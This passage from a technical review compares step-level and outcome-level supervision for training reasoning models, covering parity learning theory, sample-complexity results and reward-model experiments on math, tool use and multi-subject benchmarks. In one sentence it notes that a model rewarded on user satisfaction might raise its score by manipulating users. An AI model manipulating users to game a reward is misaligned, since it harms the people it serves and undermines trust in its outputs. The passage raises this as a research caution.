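Training fails on parity because the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network's weights, hardly depends on which subset is the right one. Any two different subsets give unrelated answers, so the gradient's variance across the possible subsets is at most a polynomial in $d$ divided by the number of subsets, which is 601 million at 32 bits. Once the differences are smaller than the precision of the calculation, training makes the same updates whatever the target is. Wies and colleagues conclude that the error stays close to 50% unless the number of updates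 is exponential in $d$.

This result applies to full gradient descent, which averages over all inputs at every update, but not to stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time. Wies and colleagues cite proofs that the stochastic version can learn parities efficiently from a specially constructed starting network.

The wider claim covers every polynomial-time learning algorithm, but it requires one of two unproved assumptions. One is the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are quick to compute with a secret key but look random to anyone who sees only their inputs and outputs. The other, from complexity theory, is that random logical formulas are hard to refute. If either holds, there is a task on which no efficient algorithm trained only on final answers can beat chance by any constant margin, but which a simple recurrent network can learn when its training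 data also includes the result of every gate.

Wies and colleagues also trained Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on the parity task. The table gives the average number of training steps before accuracy on unseen inputs passed 60%. Accuracy usually rose above 95% soon afterwards.

| Input bits | With intermediate targets | With final answers only |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79 | 185 |
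| 16 | 333 | 211,660 |
| 18 | not run | 1,534,000 |
| 32 | 1,480 | no learning after 2 million |
| 64 | 11,000 | no learning after 100,000 |
| 128 | 58,330 | no learning after 100,000 |
| 256 | 720,160 | no learning after 100,000 |

Without intermediate targets, each two bits added to the input, from 8 up to 18, multiplied the number of training steps by 4.6 to 7.7. With intermediate targets, doubling the input length multiplied it by 4 to 12. These Transformers were trained with a stochastic method, which the impossibility proof does not cover, so the gap also appears outside the proof's setting, at least for ordinary starting weights.

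### Removing some of the targets

When an intermediate target is missing, the model has to learn the next step up from that target's inputs instead. Suppose the task is to compute the parity of 32 relevant bits in a 64-bit input. The full tree has 30 intermediate targets, and every step combines two values. Without the 16 pair parities, the model has to learn the parity of each group of four from four raw bits. If only the parities of the two halves remain, each of them depends on 16 raw bits. With final answers alone, a single step depends on all 32.

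In Wies and colleagues' theorem, the upper bound on the resources needed for learning grows exponentially with this number of inputs, $N$. The parity of $N$ bits needs a polynomial of degree $N$, so the exponent of $T$ in $\phi$ becomes $16+4N$. It rises from 24 with all the targets to 32 without the targets for pairs, 80 with targets for only the two halves and 144 with no targets. A large upper bound makes the guarantee useless but doesn't show that learning is impossible. The case without targets is the only one for which Wies and colleagues also prove that learning fails.

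They used a number of sub-tasks proportional to $d$, and left open whether a constant number, however long the input, could give a similar advantage. For parity, at least, their own method can't show it. Suppose there are $k$ intermediate targets, each the parity of some of the relevant bits. Together with the final answer that makes $k+1$ steps, which between them have to use all $d/2$ relevant bits and all $k$ targets. Some step must therefore have at least

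$$\frac{d/2+k}{k+1}$$

inputs. With five targets, this is at least 7 inputs for 64 bits and at least 55 for 640 bits. The hardest step keeps growing with $d$, and the cost in the theorem grows exponentially with it. The gradient argument points the same way, because some step is still the parity of a large unknown set. Other tasks may be different, and the general question appears to be open.

The closest later result comes from *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), which removes only some of the steps from a chain of running parities. Each step in the full chain adds one more input bit to the previous result. The paper measures difficulty by the *leap*, roughly the number of new inputs a learner has to combine before any of them helps. The leap is 1 for the full chain, 2 when every second running parity is left out, and $d$ for the final answer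 alone. When the training data included such partial chains, the model learned the task even if fewer than a third of the sequences had the full chain.

The size of the gaps between the remaining targets therefore matters more than the number of missing targets. For 64 bits, leaving out every second running parity removes about half the targets and gives a leap of 2, meaning the model has to combine at most two new bits at a time. Leaving out the second half of the chain removes about as many targets, but the model then has to combine 32 new bits at once to get the final answer.

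### How many examples the final answers require

The Transformer failed at 32 bits even though the final answers contain enough information to identify the subset. A wrong subset gives the right answer on a random example half the time, so it fits 40 examples with probability $2^{-40}$. Even with 601 million wrong subsets, the chance that any of them fits all 40 is about 1 in 1,800, so 40 final answers are almost always enough. The Transformer processed about 64 million examples, counting repeats, in two million steps and learned nothing. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, would usually find the subset instantly from those 40 examples, because each example is a linear equation modulo 2.

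*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) gives a general framework that separates the number of examples a learner needs from the computation needed to learn from them. An unknown rule $f$ reads a text and appends the next token. After $T$ repetitions, the last token is the answer. Under *end-to-end* supervision, the learner sees the prompt and the answer. Under *chain-of-thought* supervision, it also sees all the tokens in between. In both cases, the learner is tested on predicting the final token for a new prompt.

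How much data this takes depends on the variety of rules the learner has to consider. For tokens that are 0 or 1, the usual measure of this variety is the VC dimension ($\text{VC}$), the largest number of inputs to which the rules can assign every possible pattern of answers. Learning a single step to within error $\varepsilon$ takes a number of examples proportional to $\text{VC}/\varepsilon$.

With complete chains, $m$ examples of length $T$ split into $mT$ examples of a single step. The rules can behave on these in at most about $(mT)^{\text{VC}}$ ways. The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of that number, as $\text{VC}\cdot\log T$. Without the chains, the data doesn't include the intermediate texts, and each prompt has up to $2^T$ possible continuations. The bound becomes $(m2^T)^{\text{VC}}$, and its logarithm grows as $\text{VC}\cdot T$. Joshi and colleagues show that this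 linear growth in $T$ is unavoidable for some classes of rules.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, prove that with full chains, the number of examples needed doesn't have to depend on the chain's length. With only final answers, it can grow with length at almost any rate between constant and linear. In one of their examples, each rule contains a secret infinite sequence of bits. If the text so far is the beginning of that sequence, the rule produces the next bit, and otherwise it produces 0. Suppose the secret sequence starts with $T$ zeros, and the prompts are 0, 00, 000 and so on, up to $T$ zeros. After $T$ steps, the final answers to these prompts are the secret bits at positions $T+1$ to $2T$, which can be anything. Learning these bits from final answers takes one example per prompt, or 1,000 examples when $T=1{,}000$, while the full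 chain for the longest prompt contains all 1,000 bits.

Hanneke and colleagues get slower growth by restricting where the secret sequence may contain ones. If ones can occur only at positions 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, or at a shifted copy of these positions, a stretch of length $T$ has at most about $\sqrt{T}$ uncertain bits, and the amount of data needed grows at that rate.

Their bound for full chains contains a factor that can be exponential in the VC dimension. Li (2026) removed that factor in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, showing that learning to reproduce a whole chain without error takes no more data, up to a constant factor, than learning one step. Li's algorithm isn't practical, because for every new prompt it has to build a graph of all the chains the rules could generate.

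*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reaches the same rate for binary tokens with a simple method, which trains several models on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote on each token. A single model that fits all the training chains can need an extra factor of $\log T$, since it has to be right at every step of a new chain. With a vote, most models must be right at each step, but different models can be wrong at different steps. For chains of 1,000 tokens and a 5% chance of failure, the method uses 16 models.

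These theorems assume that the chains are correct, that every step uses the same rule, and that the true rule is among the candidates. If each step could use a different rule, the amount of data needed would grow in proportion to $T$ even with full chains.

### Little extra data, but far more computation

Language models choose their tokens at random, so even a full chain shows only one of many possible continuations. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, extend the framework to this case. The learner now estimates the probability that the last of $M$ tokens is 1, and the error $\varepsilon$ is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the distance between the true and the estimated probabilities. They prove that

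$$m_{\text{e2e}}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \frac{40M}{\varepsilon}\,\big(1+m_{\text{CoT}}(\varepsilon/24)\big),$$

where $m_{\text{e2e}}$ and $m_{\text{CoT}}$ are the numbers of examples required with final answers and with full chains. The chain learner has to meet a stricter error target, $\varepsilon/24$. This matters, because if both learners have exactly the same target, the ratio between the two numbers can be arbitrarily large.

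The proof shows how final answers can replace chains. If a learner needs $n$ full chains, the method takes $n$ prompts without their chains, fills in the missing tokens in every possible way, and runs the chain learner on each version. One version matches the chains that really occurred, so at least one of the resulting predictors is probably good. The method then uses fresh final answers to choose among the predictors. With $nM$ missing tokens there are $2^{nM}$ versions, but the number of answers needed to choose among them grows only with the logarithm of that number, $nM$. For 100 chains of 50 tokens and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives about two million final answers. The method would also have to run the learner on more than $2^{5000}$ versions.

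For some classes of rules, the factor $M/\varepsilon$ is unavoidable. It grows only linearly with length, which is consistent with signal decay because the learner here only has to predict the final token, not judge the early steps.

For two simple classes of rules, there is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can replace the search through all the versions. Rules in both classes compute a weighted sum of the last $d$ tokens. A threshold rule outputs 1 if the sum is large enough, and a logistic rule turns the sum into the probability of outputting 1.

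| | Full chains | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule, examples | about $d$ | up to about $d^2$ |
| Threshold rule, computation | polynomial | not polynomial, if small threshold circuits are hard to learn |
| Logistic rule, examples at $M=d^2$ | about $d$ | about $d^2$ |
| Logistic rule, computation | polynomial | not polynomial, if parity with noise is hard to learn |

For threshold rules, Joshi and colleagues show that the chains make the computation easy because each visible token gives one linear inequality for the weights, and linear programming solves such systems in polynomial time. Without the chain, the intermediate tokens depend on the unknown weights, so the conditions are no longer linear. Joshi and colleagues prove that an efficient end-to-end learner would also learn small circuits of threshold gates, which would break standard cryptographic assumptions such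 as the difficulty of inverting RSA encryption. Hanneke and colleagues give the bound of about $d$ examples for full chains.

Joshi and colleagues didn't know whether the gap between $d$ and $d^2$ examples was real. Doron-Arad and colleagues use a newer result on threshold rules to prove that it is real for logistic rules with chains of $d^2$ tokens or more. With $d=100$, the gap is roughly a factor of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the table's last two rows, however, no one has yet shown that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn logistic rules from only about $d$ chains. The known efficient method uses more chains, though still a polynomial number.

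The proof for logistic rules uses hidden-subset parity. Doron-Arad and colleagues construct a rule that first counts the ones among the relevant bits. Its $k$-th token is 1 if there are at least $k$ ones and 0 otherwise, so for three ones among five input bits it writes 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The last step alternately adds and subtracts these tokens, $1-1+1-0+0=1$, which gives "odd", and then flips the answer with a fixed probability. If the learner sees the whole chain, it can fit the weights by convex optimisation, which has no false minima. If it sees only the final token, it has to learn a parity from noisy labels. Gaussian elimination fails because some of the equations are wrong, and researchers widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm works.

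The data theorems cover chains that are either complete or entirely missing, but the filling-in argument also works if each chain lacks only $h$ tokens. The number of final answers needed then grows in proportion to $h$, while the number of versions a blind search must try grows as $2^{nh}$, doubling with every missing token in the data set. Short gaps can be much easier to fill, as in the running parities example.

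Training on complete chains for a limited number of sequences avoids the search. With binary tokens and a fixed rule, the number of chains required depends on the VC dimension and the desired accuracy, not on their length. A project could then leave its other sequences without intermediate targets, as long as the prompts for the complete chains come from the same distribution as the prompts the model will receive.

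## Experiments that compare step labels with outcome labels

The theorems in the previous section are about learners that copy correct chains. Most experiments with language models instead use labels that judge steps or answers. Researchers train one reward model on step labels and another on outcome labels, use each for best-of-N selection, and check the chosen answers. In 2022, step labels made almost no difference to final answers, but in 2023 they gave clearly better results than outcome labels. Since then, which type works better has depended on the task, the kind of reward model and where the labels came from.

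### Grade-school problems, 2022

Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter language model and the GSM8K word problems, with 7,118 for training and 1,319 for testing. They fine-tuned one policy on the dataset's human-written solutions. They gave another policy only five worked examples in its prompt, then trained it with Final-Answer RL, which keeps the model's own solutions that reach the right answer.

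Uesato and colleagues trained an ORM on 96 sampled solutions per training problem, about 680,000 in total, which they labelled with the answer key. For the step labels, annotators compared a model's solution with a reference solution and marked the first "major mistake", meaning a step that was incorrect or had to be undone to reach the correct solution. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Because this set was so small, they started the PRM from the trained ORM's weights. The comparison therefore measures what a few step labels add to many outcome labels.

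At test time, each policy generated 96 solutions per problem, and the final answer was the most common one. When a reward model was used, each solution's vote was weighted in proportion to its score, which the table calls reranking. Trace error is measured only on solutions with a correct final answer.

| Training of the policy | Choice of answer | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
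| Human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final-Answer RL | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | ORM reranking | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM reranking | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final-Answer RL | ORM reranking | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| RL on ORM scores | ORM reranking | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then RL on ORM scores | ORM reranking | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then RL on PRM scores | PRM reranking | 12.9% | 3.8% |

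The gap between 14.8% and 14.1% is about nine test problems. For each model, annotators checked 200 solutions with correct answers for trace errors, so the gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is about two solutions. Both gaps are too small to show whether the ORM or the PRM is better. The gap between 12.4% and 4.4% is much larger, about 25 solutions compared with 9, although the raters often disagreed.

The high trace errors after Final-Answer RL come from the policy that had never been trained on human solutions. Uesato and colleagues also applied Final-Answer RL to a policy that had been trained on them. Its trace error under majority voting went from 11.4% to 12.1%, which is not a significant change, and ORM reranking lowered it to 3.7%. Rewarding final answers failed to teach sound steps, but these results give little sign that it damaged steps the policy had already learned.

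### Why the ORM agreed with the step labels

Uesato and colleagues found that, on 913 steps with human labels, the ORM's predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time but matched the outcome labels, which it had been trained to predict, only 77% of the time.

Uesato and colleagues found a similar result when they looked only at the final step, which suggests that early steps don't explain the whole gap. Early steps could explain part of it, because when a solution starts well and fails later, the outcome label at the first step is "wrong", which no reader could have known from that step. Their explanation is that a model without the answer key can predict whether an answer is right either by solving the problem itself or by checking whether the written steps make sense. Checking is easier, so the ORM probably learned to do that. A model that checks steps gives the 9, 18, 12 solution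 a low score, which contradicts the outcome label and agrees with a human annotator.

The trace errors fit this explanation. Among solutions with correct answers, reranking with the ORM cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%, which a scorer based only on answers could not have done. The same explanation would also explain why trace error was 5.5% after reinforcement learning on ORM scores but 12.4% after reinforcement learning on the answers themselves.

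Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may not hold in other domains. In grade-school mathematics, a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer, so checking steps is a good way to predict outcomes. If the outcome is a user's satisfaction rating, manipulating the user may raise it, and training a model to predict the rating does not teach it to score manipulation lower.

They also let the system decline to answer when the reward model's score was low. With the policy trained on human solutions and the PRM, declining 30% of the problems cut the final-answer error on the rest from 14.1% to 2.7%, a fivefold drop. The same rule gave only a threefold drop for the Final-Answer RL policy. On pre-algebra problems from the harder MATH dataset, every model had an error rate between 60% and 70%, with no clear trend by type of supervision.

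### Competition problems, 2023

Lightman and colleagues had far more step labels and a stronger base model, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, filtered from 1,085,590 raw labels. To get enough problems, they moved 4,500 of the MATH test problems into the training set and kept 500 for evaluation. Annotators knew the correct final answer but saw no reference solution. The team mostly showed them solutions with wrong final answers that its current PRM rated highly, so only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reach the correct answer, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct.

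Lightman and colleagues used the policy to generate 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems. The solution with the highest PRM score was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM was ahead at every number of solutions per problem, and its lead grew as that number rose.

A larger pool contains more correct solutions, but also more wrong ones that the scorer rates highly. On the easiest fifth of the problems, these wrong solutions made the ORM's accuracy fall slightly as the pool grew. The PRM stayed accurate on the same pools.

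Lightman and colleagues also tested both reward models on recent American school exams (AP) and mathematics contests (AMC), published after the pretraining data was collected. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

| Test | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
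| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The ORM did worse than a simple vote on all three AP exams, and its overall lead over voting came from the AMC problems. The PRM scored highest in every row. The exams are small, though, so one question in AP Calculus is worth 2.2 percentage points.

### Separating the label from the data

Lightman and colleagues trained the large PRM on PRM800K, but they trained the large ORM on 100 randomly chosen solutions per problem. The ORM's set was about ten times as large and shared no solutions with PRM800K. This was reasonable, because an ORM trained only on PRM800K would have seen mostly wrong answers. But it means the gap of 5.8 points reflects the choice and number of solutions as well as the type of label.

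A smaller experiment removed this problem. Lightman and colleagues took models pretrained with about 200 times less computation, sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and trained three reward models on exactly the same solutions:

- an ORM with labels from the answer key
- an ORM whose label was "right" only if the large PRM accepted every step
- a PRM with the large PRM's step labels, up to the first error.

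The two ORMs are trained on different labels for lucky solutions, which reach the right answer despite a mistake. The answer key marks 9, 18, 12 correct, but a large PRM that detects the first error marks it wrong. The ORM trained on the large PRM's outcome labels selected solutions noticeably better than the one trained on the answer key. The small PRM's labels contain the same information as the better ORM's plus the position of the first error, and it did better still at every amount of training data. This is the study's cleanest evidence for step labels, because it shows that labeling the first error helps even when lucky solutions are already marked wrong.

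In this smaller experiment, all the step labels came from the large PRM rather than from people. The PRM marked a step wrong whenever it gave a negative label more than a 20% probability. It applied this rule the same way to every solution, whereas human annotators are less consistent and much more expensive. The experiment shows that knowing where the first error occurs helps a model learn, but it doesn't show how many human labels would give the same benefit.

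Lightman and colleagues kept one policy fixed and never trained it with reinforcement learning, so only the choice among its solutions improved. They graded the chosen solutions by their final answers and didn't report a trace error rate. People often cite the study as evidence that process supervision makes models reason better, which is a broader claim than the one it tested. Lightman and colleagues infer from how the training works that process supervision leads to more interpretable and safer reasoning. Other researchers have since trained policies on step rewards. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), for instance, a small model reached 63.73% on GSM8K with process rewards and 53.75% with outcome rewards.

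### Why the two studies differ

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the number of step labels. In their small-scale experiment, a PRM trained on a few solutions per problem selected solutions about as well as an ORM trained on many. Uesato and colleagues had more than 400 outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one, so this trend predicts that the two kinds of supervision would perform about equally in their study. PRM800K has 48 times as many step-labelled solutions as they had.

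Task difficulty matters too, because an outcome label contains less information when most attempts fail. If half of all solutions are correct, the label carries one bit, which is the maximum. If 5% are correct, it carries 0.29 bits on average, since "wrong" was nearly certain in advance. Learning which of ten steps was the first to go wrong can add as much as $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits. On GSM8K, the policy trained on human solutions was right 59% of the time with a single attempt, so its outcome labels carried close to one bit each. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Lightman and colleagues' PRM also beat their ORM on the easiest MATH problems.

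On harder problems, more of the solutions that reach the right answer also contain errors. In ProcessBench, the share is 3.5% for GSM8K and 18.8% for MATH, though these rates are only a rough guide because they come from other models. At 3.5%, checking final answers against a key gives nearly the same labels as having an annotator check whether the whole solution is sound. If the rate is 18.8%, nearly one in five of the solutions that an ORM learns to accept contains an error. Lightman and colleagues suspect that MATH exaggerates this weakness of outcome labels.

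The stronger base model probably matters less, since step labels also gave better results in the experiment with the much smaller models. The selection method may contribute. Uesato and colleagues took a weighted vote among 96 solutions, which gives the most common answer an advantage whatever the scores are. Lightman and colleagues took the single best-scored solution out of as many as 1,860, a choice that depends entirely on the scorer. Neither study varied all these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

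### Tool use

A model that uses tools repeatedly states a thought, calls a tool such as a search engine or a calculator, and reads the result. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 485 tool-use tasks with 11 tools. For each task, human annotators checked the model's plan and every tool call, rewrote what was wrong, and let the model continue from the corrected step. The benchmark has 1,731 step labels. Across 16 models from 2024, accuracy at telling a corrected step from the faulty original had a correlation of 0.63 with final-answer accuracy.

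Nath and colleagues used the human labels only for evaluation. To train reward models, they generated new tasks and had GPT-4o judge and rewrite the steps of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the outcome reward model on whole runs and the process reward model on single steps. Each reward model then chose one of 30 attempts at each benchmark task.

With attempts from the original Llama model, the PRM's choice was correct 42.65% of the time and the ORM's 23.89%. Nath and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama model on the corrected runs. With attempts from the improved model, the PRM's choice was correct 60.25% of the time, about 11 points more than the ORM's. This was close to the share of tasks on which at least one of the 30 attempts was correct. The PRM also did better than the ORM when both were trained on only 10%, 25% or 50% of the data.

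These results depend heavily on how the step scores are combined into one score for the run. Nath and colleagues used the highest step score in each run. With the lowest score, the average or the product, the same PRM reached only 23% to 26% on the fine-tuned policy's attempts, far below the ORM. A failed search does little harm if the model tries another one, but it lowers the whole run's score when the lowest score or the product is used. The highest-scoring step tended to come near the end of the chosen runs. Used this way, the PRM works more like an estimate of eventual success than a check that every step was sound.

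Accuracy also depended on what each label covered. The 60.25% came from one label for each complete step, including the tool's output. Without the output, accuracy was 55.43%. Separate labels for the thought, the choice of tool and the input to the tool gave 49.48% with the output and 45.70% without it, so finer labels made selection worse. Nath and colleagues compared these four variants on the same benchmark they used for the main result. Picking the best of the four gave it an advantage over the single ORM, but that hardly explains a lead of 19 points on the original model's attempts.

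### Fourteen subjects

The advantage of step labels has been harder to find outside mathematics and tool use. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *VersaPRM* that PRMs trained on mathematics transfer poorly to other subjects. On law questions, a mathematics PRM improved on majority voting by 1.3%, compared with 7.9% for their own PRM, which was trained on many subjects. They did not compare PRMs with ORMs.

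Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, used their data for that comparison. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten answer options per question in 14 subjects, including law, history and engineering. Lee and colleagues trained four reward models from the same base model. Two are discriminative and output a score directly. The other two are generative and write a check of the solution before giving a verdict. Their score is the probability that the verdict is "yes", averaged over ten checks. Each reward model chose among 16 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

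| Choice of solution | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One random solution | 50.27% |
| Majority vote | 57.16% |
| Discriminative ORM | 65.38% |
| Discriminative PRM | 65.55% |
| Generative ORM | 70.02% |
| Generative PRM | 64.26% |
| A perfect selector | 86.05% |

The discriminative ORM and PRM tied, while the generative ORM beat the generative PRM by almost six points. The generative ORM also did best overall on solutions from four other policies. It outperformed the discriminative models but was much slower, taking about 0.057 seconds per solution compared with 0.0005.

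On mathematics, the same researchers got the usual result that a discriminative PRM beats a discriminative ORM. They trained both on PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues had considered unsuitable for an ORM because it contains so many wrong solutions. The comparison therefore favours the PRM more than one using a random sample of solutions might have.

The comparison on MMLU-Pro is biased the other way, in favor of the ORM. The outcome labels come from an answer key and are almost free of errors. The step labels come from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, because hiring experts in 14 subjects would have been expensive. Lee and colleagues showed separately that a discriminative PRM is very sensitive to wrong step labels. Their result is good evidence about automatic step labels in these subjects, but it doesn't show how an ORM would compare with a PRM trained on careful human labels.

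The generative PRM was also at a disadvantage because its training data were filtered more strictly. Lee and colleagues had another language model write checks as training examples and kept those that agreed with the labels. The ORM's checks had to agree only on the final verdict, while the PRM's had to agree on every step up to the first error. If each step verdict agrees 95% of the time, 77% of the checks pass for solutions with five steps, but only 36% for solutions with twenty. The PRM ended up with 94,156 checks, mostly of shorter solutions, and the ORM with 171,780. Better step labels and a looser filter let more checks through, but they hardly reduced the mismatch in length and didn't improve selection. It is unclear how much of the six-point gap the filter caused.

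### Long solutions and recoveries

Lee and colleagues also argue that PRMs have a basic problem with long solutions. Suppose a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, and accepts a solution only if it accepts every step. It then rejects 18% of correct ten-step solutions and 64% of correct fifty-step solutions. Similarly, they prove that the expected squared error in the logarithm of the score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps for a PRM that multiplies its step scores, but stays below a constant for an ORM.

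The contrast comes partly from the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that an ORM's random error doesn't grow with solution length, although a long solution could well be harder to judge as a whole. It also uses the product of the step scores, whereas the experiments used the lowest score. The measurements give some independent support. As solutions got longer, both PRMs became worse, relative to the ORMs, at predicting whether the answer was right. Across subjects, the generative PRM's gain over majority voting correlated at −0.608 with the average number of steps. The other three correlations, between −0.058 and 0.399, are too weak to mean much with 14 subjects.

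*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found a related problem with language models that judge research agents. The judges were less accurate when they had to pick one verified run from a group that also contained four to seven flawed ones than when they compared two runs. Their accuracy fell most when they judged the process, which meant following several long records at once, and less when they compared final reports.

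In Lee and colleagues' analysis of ProcessBench, 15.3% of the cases were solutions with a wrong step and a right answer, and both PRMs did particularly badly on them. The larger PRMs did worse than the smaller ones, while the ORMs improved with size. Lee and colleagues treat these solutions as recoveries, in which the model corrects an earlier mistake, but their definition also includes the solution 9, 18, 12, where nothing is corrected. They count a PRM as mistaken whenever it rejects a solution with the right answer, but by Uesato and colleagues' trace error, a reward model should reject 9, 18, 12. Whether the ORM or the PRM is better on such solutions depends on whether the user wants a correct answer or a correct argument.

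As in 2022, reward models trained on outcomes had learned to use the intermediate steps as well as the answers. When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps of these solutions with steps from other solutions and left the final step unchanged, the ORMs' performance dropped sharply, and it dropped more for the larger model.

### Step checking learned from outcomes

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* gives the clearest modern version of that finding. In its method, TIPS, the model writes out a check of the solution and labels every step, but is rewarded only for predicting the outcome. ProcessBench then tests whether the model can find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. The F1 score combines the model's accuracy on solutions with an error and solutions without one.

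A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions reached an F1 of 85.2, compared with 56.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K's human step labels. The base models differ by more than a generation, so this comparison doesn't show that outcome labels are better than human step labels. Before this training, the Qwen3 model already scored 60.3, more than the model trained on step labels, so its improvement to 85.2 is a fairer measure of what it learned from outcome training.

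Comparisons on a single base model show that the written check matters. A version of Qwen3 that doesn't reason at length by default went from 63.8 to 77.7 with TIPS. Two older methods that derive step scores from outcome labels without a written check reached 28.6 and 26.7 when trained on the same 3,200 solutions. With 197,000 solutions, they reached 45.3 and 41.5. A PRM trained on step labels estimated from rollouts reached 61.7.

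The gains were smaller for agents that use tools and search for information, where finding the first error improved by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average. One model got worse on one of the four agent benchmarks. This fits the 2022 warning that outcomes provide less information about steps when the steps determine the outcome less closely.

Outcome labels can also supplement step labels. Gan and colleagues tested reward models on 500 MATH problems, averaging over six policies and pools of 8 to 128 solutions. Adding outcome labels to an existing process-supervised model, CRM, raised the accuracy of its choices from 72.1% to 73.4%. Their own method for combining the two kinds of label reached 74.4%, slightly higher than a PRM trained on many more step labels.

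## Where in a sequence a few labels should go

Most of the step-trained reward models in the previous section learned from solutions with every step labelled, at least up to the first error. Labelling only a few steps in each solution would be a cheaper alternative if those labels also carried information about the steps in between.

### Labels that cover the whole prefix

Suppose a model writes 20-step solutions and has an independent 5% chance of getting each step wrong. If an annotator gives step 20 the local label "right", the chance that step 5 is wrong is still 5%. If step 20 instead gets the prefix label "right", the chance of an error drops to zero for every step. The prefix label "wrong" is much less informative. It raises the chance that step 5 is wrong from 5% to only 7.8%, because the error could be in any of the 20 steps. At this error rate, 36% of solutions would get the prefix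 label "right" at step 20 and 64% would get "wrong".

Emadi's k-step supervision attaches a local label to every k-th step, but his results on placement concern what he calls inspections, which are measurements of the abstract state at one point. Examples include a check of the whole prefix, a milestone test or a partial score. The results therefore don't apply to a project that checks every tenth step in isolation. A value label counts as an inspection because the chance of success from a given point depends on the state that the earlier steps have produced.

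To give step 20 a prefix label, a person usually has to read all 20 steps, and could label each one along the way with little extra effort. Sparse prefix labels therefore save much work only if a person or program can check the state without going back through the earlier steps. For example, a machinist can measure a half-finished part with a gauge, and a programmer can run tests on half-finished code. In the problem (3+5)×2−4, a program can compare the result of the second step with the known value, 16.

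### How far apart checkpoints can be

A checkpoint, meaning an inspection partway through, gives an early error a nearer place to show up. In the signal decay bound, the distance from step $t$ to the end of the sequence becomes the distance to the next checkpoint $u$:

$$\chi^2\big(P_{Y_u}^{(0)}\,\|\,P_{Y_u}^{(1)}\big) \le \eta^{\,u-t}\,\Delta^2 ,$$

where $Y_u$ is the result of the inspection. Take the earlier example in which errors are fatal and each later step succeeds 95% of the time. A learner that sees only the outcome 50 steps later needs 38 trials of the right first step to be 95% sure of seeing a success. With a prefix label ten steps after the first one, it needs four.

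The hardest step to judge is the one at the start of the longest gap. If $m$ checkpoints divide $H$ steps into $m+1$ gaps, the longest gap has at least $\lceil H/(m+1)\rceil$ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up. Equal spacing achieves this minimum, so it is the best placement when the signal decays at the same rate everywhere. To keep the longest gap within the critical horizon, the number of checkpoints must satisfy

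$$m \;\ge\; \left\lceil \frac{H}{H_{\text{crit}}} \right\rceil - 1 .$$

For example, with 10,000 sequences of 200 steps, $\eta=0.8$ and $\Delta^2=0.2$, the horizon is $\ln(2000)/\ln(1/0.8)$, or about 34.1 steps. Since $200/34.1 \approx 5.9$, each sequence must be split into at least six segments, which takes five checkpoints. Equal spacing puts them at steps 33, 66, 100, 133 and 166. With only four, the longest gap would be 40 steps.

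Five is the smallest workable number of checkpoints per sequence, but using more can reduce the total amount of labeling. The table gives the same bound for other numbers of checkpoints, without the small correction for the permitted error $\epsilon$.

| Checkpoints per sequence | Longest gap | Minimum number of sequences | Labels in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | about $10^{20}$ | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,616 | 150,464 |
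| 5 | 34 | 9,861 | 49,305 |
| 9 | 20 | 434 | 3,906 |
| 19 | 10 | 47 | 893 |
| 39 | 5 | 16 | 624 |
| 199 | 1 | 7 | 1,393 |

Going from 5 checkpoints to 39 multiplies the labels per sequence by about eight but divides the number of sequences by more than 600. The total number of labels is lowest when the gap is close to $1/\ln(1/\eta)$, which is 4.5 steps here. The critical horizon is thus the longest gap that can work, but the gap that needs the fewest labels is much shorter. Emadi also gives a budget formula that covers both the final test and the checkpoints. For his 50-stage semiconductor line, a final test costs $10 per wafer and an inspection costs $50. The minimum budget is about $137,000 with no inspections and about $14,000 with one in the middle.

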